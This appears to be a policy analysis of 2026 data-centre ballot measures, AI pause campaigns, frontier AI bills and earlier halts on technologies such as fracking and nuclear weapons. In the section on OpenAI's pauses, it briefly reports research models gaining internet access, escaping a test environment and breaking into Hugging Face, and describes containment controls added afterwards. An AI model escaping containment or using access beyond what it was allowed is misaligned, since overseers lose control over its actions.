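Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the side seeking tighter limits won all but one. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned sites that use more than 25 MW, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans. In August, the National League of Cities had listed only three permanent bans nationwide. Although that list was incomplete, Ohio's nine bans in one day were a big increase.

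Many of the other votes changed less than their margins suggest, because they were advisory or covered a single site.

| Place | Date (2026) | Question | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | Require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts | 66% yes | Binding on future districts |
| Monterey Park, California | June | Ban data centres | 88% yes | Binding throughout the city |
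| Wrightstown, Wisconsin | August | Support data centres in the village | 87% no | Advisory |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | November | Require voter approval for projects above $450 million on one site | 63% yes | Binding at that site |
| Joliet, Illinois | November | Let the council approve AI data centres | Nearly 80% no | Advisory |
| Harwood, North Dakota | November | Review large projects more strictly | 76% no | Existing rules stay |

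A data-centre proposal for the former General Motors plant in Janesville had already failed before the vote, according to *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026), so the measure gives residents a veto over future proposals. Business groups object that the land has stood vacant for two decades, needs a $30 million clean-up and will now attract fewer investors. They have a point, since the rule would also apply to a large factory. In Port Washington, where business groups sued to block the measure, construction continues on a $15 billion campus.

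The industry's only win in November, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a doubtful one. Voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital is already developing there. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor opposed the measure but disputes that the result was a simple verdict on data centres.

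Voters have also removed officials. In November 2025 Georgians replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates their electricity prices with Democrats who had campaigned on rising bills. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out four council members soon after the council approved a $6 billion data centre. Defeats like these probably worry other councils more than advisory votes do.

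The record of 40 wins out of 41 makes the campaign look more successful than it was, because it leaves out efforts that never reached the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records several from the spring. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. Campaigners in Joplin, also in Missouri, collected about 2,800 signatures but needed about 5,000. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a similar number because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A proposed statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July and seems to have missed its target, since November's measures were all local.

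Campaigners may also get less than they ask for. The Memphis council chose its 135-day pause over a longer one. BDC Network's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) describes the alternative as a one-year halt, but the version that tied 6–6 was for 18 months, so the council may have considered both. Neither longer pause would have shut down xAI's two existing sites in the area.

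### Races for governor

Abigail Spanberger's victory in Virginia's governor's race in November 2025 was an early sign that data centres could matter in a state election. She had linked high utility bills to a demand that data centres "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. She asked for conditions rather than a halt. A year later, nine of the 20 nominees Barkin and colleagues examined wanted a pause.

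The most important of these races was in Texas. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott welcomed Google's chief executive and called the state "the epicenter of AI development". In July 2026 his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called for a halt to new approvals. Abbott's two freezes followed in August and September. Bickerton cites a University of Texas poll from mid-August in which 57% of registered voters opposed a data centre in their community and 30% supported one.

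Abbott lost on 3 November, and ten days later his office told the environmental agency to resume permits. The timing suggests he imposed the freeze largely because of the election, although the grid operator had also just finished collecting the information he had requested.

Hinojosa's victory is much weaker evidence that data centres decided the race. Abbott had already stopped approvals, so a Texan who cared only about a pause had less reason to switch to her. Democrats were also winning across the country. Her promise goes further than his order, because she wants to keep the halt until the legislature ends subsidies and makes developers prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. She also wants to make water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply.

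Georgia also elected a governor who wants a pause, Keisha Lance Bottoms. Oregon had begun one before the election. It stopped leasing or offering state land to data centres, then in October extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, and New York's has yet to sign the stricter bill, which is on its way to her desk.

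### The moratorium bill in Congress

Congress has passed neither the data-centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez nor the superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, but not by enough to pass a moratorium alone. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put them at 256 of 435 House seats and 55 of 100 Senate seats, with a few races uncalled. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a moratorium, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber. That would take at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman has already rejected the idea. A national moratorium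 therefore has little chance before Trump leaves office in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

### Three proposals on frontier AI

Regulation of frontier models has better prospects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

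| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Form in early December | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
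| Main requirement | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards for release and for use inside the company |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator chooses to set them |

Only the SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development directly. It would let the government's AI testing institute make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include computing power. The institute could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, the step that many supporters of a pause fear most.

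The MONITOR Act might slow companies indirectly, because they earn less from a model they can't release. But they could still use the model privately to help build the next one. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials a power that they might never use, so it would not itself slow anything. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in April 2027, they would start in October 2028, later than the date by which many experts thought an intelligence explosion was plausible. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, and may matter more. The sponsors published their outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan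 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, stresses support from both parties, though so far that support includes only one Republican.

Safety groups have had more success in the states, though they have not won a halt there. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even the Trump administration has moved towards oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does. A White House group called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

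Groups that want a pause also ask Congress for less. On 16 September the Future of Life Institute and Humans in Control, a partner in the October walkout, joined many other organisations in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum, but not for a halt. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published their letter. Asking for less was sensible if they wanted senators to act soon, but Congress could grant everything in the letter without meeting the pause campaign's central demand.

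### What companies have conceded

The companies have made two main concessions. In March 2026 they pledged to pay for their data centres' power and grid equipment, and Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google have backed away from non-disclosure agreements. Some developers now also offer credits towards household electricity bills.

These concessions answer common complaints about data centres, but none commits a company to build fewer of them. Companies also give up fairly little by making them. Barkin and colleagues expected developers to end up paying for infrastructure anyway, and residents would soon have found out which company was building in their town. The electricity pledge would be worth much more to households as a law, because they have no obvious way to enforce a promise made to the president.

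Voluntary promises may still have some force. WilmerHale warns companies to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertised a promise and then broke it could face an investigation, especially once Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January.

*Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) describes a Wisconsin village that turned down a data centre even though the developer had offered wider-ranging investments and protections than any before it. Companies that make concessions to avoid a moratorium may find that some residents do not want a data centre on any terms.

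### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI is the only leading developer known to have halted a substantial part of its frontier work in 2026, and no law required it to. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access.

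OpenAI restarted under tighter controls. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These were real changes, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume. The campaign wants outsiders to make those decisions for every developer at once.

Protesters probably had little to do with either pause. The August pause followed the disclosure in July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, and the September one followed another containment failure. Political pressure may have helped. Sanders wrote to the company in August, and its chief executive warned publicly about losing control of AI six days before the second pause. But an AI company has its own reasons to stop a model it cannot contain, including the risk of lawsuits and theft.

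### What caused the changes

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out several popular explanations. The table sets the main pressures against what followed them.

| Pressure | When it was strongest | What it helps to explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity prices | From mid-2025 | Spanberger's campaign and the companies' electricity pledge | OpenAI's pauses |
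| Proposals for large local sites | From 2025 | Most local moratoria and ballot measures | The frontier AI bills |
| AI incidents | July to September 2026 | OpenAI's pauses and demands for binding safety rules | The surge in moratoria by June 2026 |
| Elections | Autumn 2025 and 2026 | Abbott's freezes and the strength of the latest bills in Congress | OpenAI's pauses |
| Street protests | October to December 2026 | Publicity and new alliances | Abbott's freezes or OpenAI's pauses, which came earlier |

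Rising electricity prices explain the companies' pledge well. The cost of reserving power in the mid-Atlantic region rose about ninefold for the year that began in June 2025, and the companies made their pledge in March 2026, before most of the local moratoria existed. They may have foreseen the moratoria, but they already faced angry electricity customers and a president who wanted to show that he was protecting household budgets.

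High prices explain the moratoria themselves less well, because prices affect a whole region at once, while the early moratoria appeared in the places where developers wanted to build. Later in 2026, towns began to act before receiving any proposals, so news from elsewhere and fear of becoming the next site probably played a part too.

The incidents came too late to start the wave of moratoria, but they changed the argument in Washington. The letter ARI published cites the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts as the reason for a strong response. The election then made such a response more likely. Trahan first wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who is not formally on the revised version. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Legislators can't draft long bills from nothing in a month, so the election probably did more to make the proposals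 ambitious than to bring them about.

Protest has worked much better at local board meetings. The board in Lysander, New York, adopted its moratorium in front of a crowd of residents, whereas no comparable decision followed the October walkout. The Lysander protest probably did better because the board had the authority to do what the residents wanted and its members needed their votes.

The pause campaign may have had more influence through its ideas. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill cites the 2023 open letter, and the SAFE AI Act would provide something close to the way to "deliberately pace" development that AI company employees requested in July 2026. Nobody can say how much credit the protesters deserve for that. The employees have more standing than the protesters with legislators on a technical subject, and the incidents supported their warnings within weeks.

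### Two readings of the midterms

Observers disagree about whether the midterms were a vote on AI. The day after the election, Hashim argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He thought the result would still decide AI policy, because Democrats needed few Republican votes and the industry's political groups had done badly. He expected a strong frontier AI law within months and listed data-centre moratoria only as a possibility.

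WilmerHale gives AI a larger role. It accepts that many factors drove the result but says AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue", with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

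An exit poll seems to favour the second reading. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites NBC's finding that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can call several issues major, and the figure does not measure how many would have voted differently without this one. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) offers a plausible link between the two readings. It suggests that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

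Individual candidates' results are also hard to interpret. According to Bickerton, Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. Groups that set out to punish allies of the AI industry targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Gage warns that most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the national swing. The same problem affects Newsweek's comparison if more Republicans than Democrats supported data centres. A better test would compare Democratic gains in counties that had a data-centre dispute with gains in otherwise similar counties that did not.

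Hashim is probably right about the cause, since a swing that large reached many places where nobody was proposing a data centre. But in the local measures people voted directly on data centres, and the results leave little doubt about what those voters wanted. The disagreement matters less for policy than it seems, because politicians act on what they believe won the election. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, treats the midterms as a mandate for AI safeguards and argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. She has an interest in that reading because she sponsors one of the bills, but she will also have a vote as a member of the new majority.

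### Why the data-centre campaign has won more

The main reason is that developers need permission to build a data centre, and thousands of local bodies can withhold it. US companies don't need a permit to start training a frontier model. The data-centre campaign can therefore use powers that already exist, while the pause campaign has to persuade Congress, and then other countries, to create new ones.

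Campaigning in many places also makes each defeat less damaging. When a petition failed in Joplin, campaigners in Ohio could carry on, and 41 communities voted in a single day. The United States has no national referendum, so supporters of a pause cannot put the question to the whole country, even if polls suggest they might win. They have to get past the House, the Senate and a president who opposes them.

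A partial victory is also worth more to a town's residents than to campaigners for an AI pause. A moratorium spares the residents the noise and the power lines even if the developer builds the same campus 50 miles away, and they can still use AI services from data centres elsewhere. A pause by one AI company or one state does little to reduce the danger if its competitors carry on. The pause campaign therefore needs nearly all of them to stop, and everyone would then forgo the benefits of further AI development.

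The comparison slightly favours the data-centre campaign, which counts small gains as wins. Memphis's short pause, for example, leaves existing sites running. OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days, but it stopped training of the company's most capable models, which no town's moratorium has done. A supporter who wants to slow AI might reasonably value that pause more than several hundred local measures that have delayed only three projects.

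The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts could narrow the gap between the campaigns. Either would let an official block a frontier model before its release, much as a zoning board can refuse a data-centre campus. Supporters of a pause could then contest individual decisions, each with a known date and a named person responsible, instead of having to win a halt to the whole industry in one vote.

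## What earlier campaigns for a halt achieved

Campaigners have often tried to halt technologies they thought dangerous, with mixed results. New York's pause on fracking became a permanent ban, but the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze did not achieve one, although up to a million people attended one of its rallies. Protest can change elections and sometimes laws, but the outcome of these campaigns depended more on who had the power to refuse and whether anyone else could continue with the technology.

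### How public attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely stay focused on a domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, only a few experts are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who benefits from things as they are. Interest declines as some people become discouraged or bored and a newer problem emerges. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that politicians created at the peak usually survive.

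Downs's main example was the environment. *Environment an enduring concern*, in Resources, describes a 1965 Gallup poll in which 17% of Americans chose pollution as one of the three national problems most in need of government attention. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% did. That December, the Environmental Protection Agency opened and Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and both are still in place.

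*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity. In five areas where Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Government grew for much of that time anyway, and a new office does not always mean a new policy, so the figure may overstate the lasting effect of a burst of public attention.

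According to extracts from Downs's article reprinted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), problems fade faster from public attention when they hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and are no longer exciting. Noise from data centres fits this description well, because few people live beside one and many use its services. Electricity bills fit it less well, because households across a region pay them every month.

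Losing control of AI would affect everyone, but most people have not yet suffered from it. Public attention therefore depends on incidents like those of summer 2026, and could drop if a year passed without one. Supporters of a pause have good reason to seek a law or a regulator while the public is still alarmed, even if the result is less than they want.

### Rain and the Tea Party

People tend to protest where opinion is already moving, so it is hard to tell whether a protest changes anything. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. The organisers could not move the date to avoid rain, and rain kept people at home.

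The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that did not, adjusting for how often each county normally gets rain in April. The two groups had voted alike in 2008. If rain affected later politics only by shrinking the rallies, any later difference between the groups would be due to the lower turnout at the rallies.

In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republicans won extra votes equal to about 1% of the population in counties where the weather was dry for the rallies. The Democratic vote hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought more conservatives to the polls without keeping many Democrats away. Each additional protester produced an estimated 12.6 Republican votes, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 21. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted 2 to 3 points more conservatively in 2009, on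 a 100-point scale where the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 85 points apart.

One protester could produce that many votes by becoming an organiser. Many local Tea Party groups began with people who met at a rally and went on to recruit others and raise money. Li and Martin (2025) found in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* that Fox News did not noticeably increase the size of the early rallies, but later raised donations and primary votes for Tea Party candidates. The campaign to pause AI does not have a television network supporting it.

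The size of the effect is doubtful. The researchers' nationwide estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes is only about seven per protester. Weather may also affect politics in other ways, such as by keeping reporters away. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables linked to the weather. He calculates that many of these links are strong enough to overturn published results. But chance is unlikely to explain the Tea Party findings. When Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date gave as large an overall effect.

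### Peaceful and violent protest

*Do protests work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that use weather in this way, including Omar Wasow's 2020 work on black-led protests in the 1960s. Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest held in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away. He focused on counties that were at least 90% white. Peaceful protests nearby raised the Democratic vote share in those counties by about 1.6 percentage points, and violent ones lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

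Wasow then used rainfall to check his result for violent protest. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, riots broke out in many cities, and fewer people took part where it rained. From this difference, he estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. His simpler comparisons of the same riots gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

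The finding about peaceful protest has no such check, and Dickens rates it as low-quality evidence because marches may have taken place near counties where voters were already changing their minds. Wasow's explanation for the contrast is plausible, though. Newspapers treated peaceful marches as a story about civil rights, especially when the police attacked the marchers, and riots as a story about disorder. If that is right, violence against a data centre or a laboratory's staff would probably damage both AI campaigns, even if the great majority of their supporters had nothing to do with it.

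### Why most protests change little

Researchers tend to study famous movements, which could make protest look more effective than it is. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) avoided this bias by examining 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to the climate. The protests generated much online activity but had minimal effects on opinion, voting and legislation. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which increased support for Democrats and led to more legislative activity on racial issues.

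Size does not explain the exception. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), an earlier version of the study, notes that the Women's March of 2017 drew more than 4 million people without a consistent effect on opinion. Online interest in a typical protest returned to its usual level within two weeks. Even the smallest protest waves in the study drew close to 30,000 people, probably more than ten times as many as the October 2026 walkout for an AI freeze.

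These findings need not contradict the Tea Party study. Gethin and Pons measured whether protests changed public opinion and found that they mostly did not. The Tea Party rallies mattered largely because they left behind local groups that worked for the next year and a half. A small protest could therefore be useful if it recruits organisers, even if nobody else notices it. PauseAI can more realistically hope to do this than to change national opinion with a march.

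Dickens is more optimistic about protest and thinks there is a 90% chance that it works in some circumstances. He discloses that he has donated to PauseAI US, but he left a study that found a positive effect from Black Lives Matter protests out of his average, because rain a month before the protests predicted votes nearly as well as rain during them. His average therefore uses only two studies, one of the Tea Party and one of the Women's March. Both measured votes in elections, so they do not show that protesters can get a particular law passed.

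State and local governments may respond more readily. Sato and Haselswerdt (2022) tracked gun legislation weekly in every state from 2017 to 2019 and found that gun-control bills were more likely to advance when there were marches supporting them. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* cites research in which cities with large, sustained and well-organised Black Lives Matter protests adopted more police reforms. Both findings are correlations, and activists may have been strongest where politicians already agreed with them. Still, the findings fit the experience of data-centre campaigners, who have done far better with town boards than in Congress.

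### Four earlier halts

Madestam's and Wasow's methods measure a rally's effect on votes. They cannot show why one halt lasts and another never starts, but the four cases below help explain this. Dublin and Singapore share a column because both paused data centres and later allowed them again under conditions.

| | Nuclear weapons freeze | Fracking in New York | New genetically modified crops in the EU | Data centres in Dublin and Singapore |
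|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | The US and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | No permits for large-scale fracking | No new approvals before stricter rules on labelling and tracing | No new sites while power or land is short |
| Breadth of support | About 70% in polls | A closely divided public, with about 170 local bans or pauses | Wide public distrust, environmental groups and supermarkets | Irish climate groups and some opposition parties; mainly officials in Singapore |
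| Who could grant it | The president, Congress and the Soviet leadership | The governor | A minority of governments, if the European Commission did not overrule them | The grid operator and regulator in Ireland; the government in Singapore |
| Could rivals carry on? | Yes, which would have defeated the purpose | Yes, in Pennsylvania | Yes, outside the EU | Yes, in other countries |
| Result | No freeze, but arms treaties from 1987 | A pause in 2008 and a ban in 2014 | A halt of more than five years, and very little cultivation since | Conditions from 2022 in Singapore and 2025 in Dublin |

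The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980 with a short proposal by Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but it was not binding, and later that month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in the 1984 election, and the campaign lost momentum.

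In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, going further than a freeze would have for those weapons. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. It probably made Reagan keener to show that he wanted arms control, but the agreement also depended on Gorbachev, who came to power after the campaign had peaked. PauseAI's supporters could reasonably hope for similar indirect influence, but they could not count on a negotiating partner like Gorbachev.

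New York's halt to large-scale fracking began in July 2008, when Governor David Paterson ordered officials to update the state's environmental review to cover it. Fracking releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. The state issued no permits for large-scale fracking during the review, which lasted more than six years. Residents packed hearings and submitted tens of thousands of comments, and many towns adopted their own bans. In June 2014 the state's highest court ruled that towns could use zoning to exclude gas drilling.

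Paterson's successor, Andrew Cuomo, announced a statewide ban six weeks after his re-election that November. His health commissioner had concluded that too much about the risks was unknown. Officials also calculated that local bans and other restrictions already put about 60% of the state's main shale formation off limits, so drilling would bring smaller economic benefits than they had expected. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020, so a later governor cannot end it alone.

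The European halt on genetically modified crops was never written into law. Companies needed approval for each new crop, and the European Union stopped granting it after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. These five of the 15 members had enough votes to block the required majority. The European Commission could legally have pushed approvals through, but did not want to overrule so many governments on an unpopular subject.

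Approvals resumed in May 2004, after the new rules took effect. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization agreed with the United States, Canada and Argentina that the halt had caused undue delay. The ruling made little difference to what European farmers grew. The EU has since approved dozens of modified crops for import, mostly for animal feed, but only one new crop for cultivation, a potato that its maker withdrew after two years. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so.

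Dublin's pause on new data centres came from pressure on the electricity grid. Data centres used 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021, mostly around Dublin. The regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to judge new applications by whether the local grid could cope and whether the site could supply its own power. EirGrid indicated that it would connect no more data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028. Sites with earlier contracts kept growing, so data centres' share of electricity use rose to 22% by 2024. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new connections, which require data centres to have generators or batteries on or near the site to match their demand, and eventually to match 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable power.

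Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres were on course to use 7% of its electricity. It ended the pause in 2022 with a competition based on efficiency and economic value. More than 20 applicants entered, and in 2023 the government awarded four of them a total of about 80 MW of capacity. Meanwhile, developers had moved across the strait to Johor in Malaysia. Capacity there grew from about 10 MW in 2021 to more than 1,000 MW by 2024, counting sites planned or under construction.

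Four cases chosen in this way cannot give a success rate. People remember the campaign against fracking in New York and the nuclear freeze because both were large and dramatic, while most failed demands for a halt left little record. The rate would also depend on how one counted Dublin and Singapore, where officials concerned about power and land did more than protesters to bring about the pauses. Both could count as successes if the goal was better data centres, but as failures if it was to have no more of them. The cases can still show how a halt lasts or ends.

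### An authority that can refuse

New York's governor could stop fracking on his own, and Singapore's government could do the same with data centres. The nuclear freeze needed agreement from the White House, both chambers of Congress and Moscow, and popular support could not make up for that. The freeze was well ahead in the polls, while New Yorkers were closely divided on fracking for most of the pause.

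Data-centre campaigners can appeal to town boards and governors, but higher authorities can overrule local ones. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted to exclude new data centres from their area, but the national government reversed the decision. West Virginia has taken similar powers from its counties. A governor can end a halt as easily as begin one, as Governor Abbott did with environmental permits in Texas, so campaigners who win an executive order need to turn it into law, as New York did with fracking.

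No equivalent authority could impose a pause in frontier AI, since Congress and the president could not stop Chinese laboratories. The few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them could slow everyone's progress by restricting supply, but they would first have to agree to do so. The frontier AI bills now in Congress would solve only the domestic part of the problem.

### How much the industry already matters

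Fracking companies had leases in New York but no large-scale wells there, so the ban shut down almost no existing operations. Gas prices had also roughly halved since 2008, which made the wells they could no longer drill less valuable. European farmers had barely begun to plant genetically modified crops, and supermarkets had removed them from their own-brand products. In contrast, Ireland's government counts Google, Microsoft and Meta among its most important investors and never wanted data centres to leave for good.

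Lasting data-centre bans are therefore most likely in places that have few data centres and little need for them. Many rural counties are like this, but a ban there stops little construction. Where the industry matters as much as it does in Loudoun County or Texas, a halt is more likely to be replaced by conditions on new data centres, as it was in Dublin.

An AI pause faces a serious obstacle because most of the leading laboratories are American, so the United States has the most to lose from a pause and its agreement matters most. A country without a frontier laboratory would lose almost nothing by forbidding frontier training, but its ban would not slow AI. The comparison with fracking suggests that a halt is easier to win before an industry is established. This gives a ban on superintelligence some advantage over a pause on current models, because no company yet earns money from superintelligence.

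### What happens if nobody decides

New York's pause lasted six years partly because it could continue without any further decision. The state issued no permits while the review was unfinished, so each delay in the review extended the pause. Deadlock between governments also kept new crops out of Europe. Inaction hurt the nuclear freeze campaign, because factories would keep making warheads until someone ordered them to stop.

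Unlike the fracking pause, most data-centre moratoria, including Hochul's order in New York, expire on a set date even if officials have not finished their work. Texas instead tied its halt on grid connections to an audit, which needed only about four months. Loudoun's requirement for a special exception is weaker than a moratorium in the short run, because the board can approve a project at any time. But it may last much longer, because it has no end date and every project fails unless the board votes for it.

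American towns can copy the fracking pause only to a limited extent, because courts are suspicious of long moratoria. A state that suspends one type of permit during a genuine review would be in a stronger legal position.

American AI companies can currently train a new model unless a law stops them, so they benefit when Congress is divided. A licensing law would reverse this. If developers needed approval before releasing a model, as under the MONITOR Act, disagreement among officials could delay a release without anyone voting for a pause. Much would depend on the details, since automatic approval after 90 days would again let developers proceed unless officials acted. Still, supporters of a pause might gain more from a permanent licence requirement than from a six-month halt.

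### Whether others can carry on

New York's ban did not reduce fracking nationally. Pennsylvania lies over the same shale, and its gas production grew about twentyfold between 2008 and 2014. New Yorkers kept burning gas from other states, just as European farmers kept feeding their animals imported genetically modified soya. Both halts survived because many supporters mainly wanted to protect their own water or fields, and they could do that even if their neighbours didn't join them.

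Singapore's pause changed where companies built data centres but probably had little effect on how much computing the region gained. A similar result could be enough for residents who want to keep a data centre off nearby farmland, but it would not achieve the aims of campaigners who want to cut emissions or slow AI.

An AI pause is much closer to the nuclear freeze. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The Americans kept testing, and after 18 months the Soviets started again. A laboratory or a country that paused frontier training alone would face the same pressure to resume.

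A later halt on nuclear tests went better. By 1992 Russia had again stopped testing, and Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests. President Clinton extended it, and the United States carried out no more nuclear explosions for over three decades. Both countries already had thousands of working warheads, so they gave up fairly little, and instruments could detect a large underground explosion from far away. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on only the largest training runs, which need sites that satellites can see. Governments would find such a limit easier to agree on and check than a general pause, but developers could still improve their models with smaller runs.
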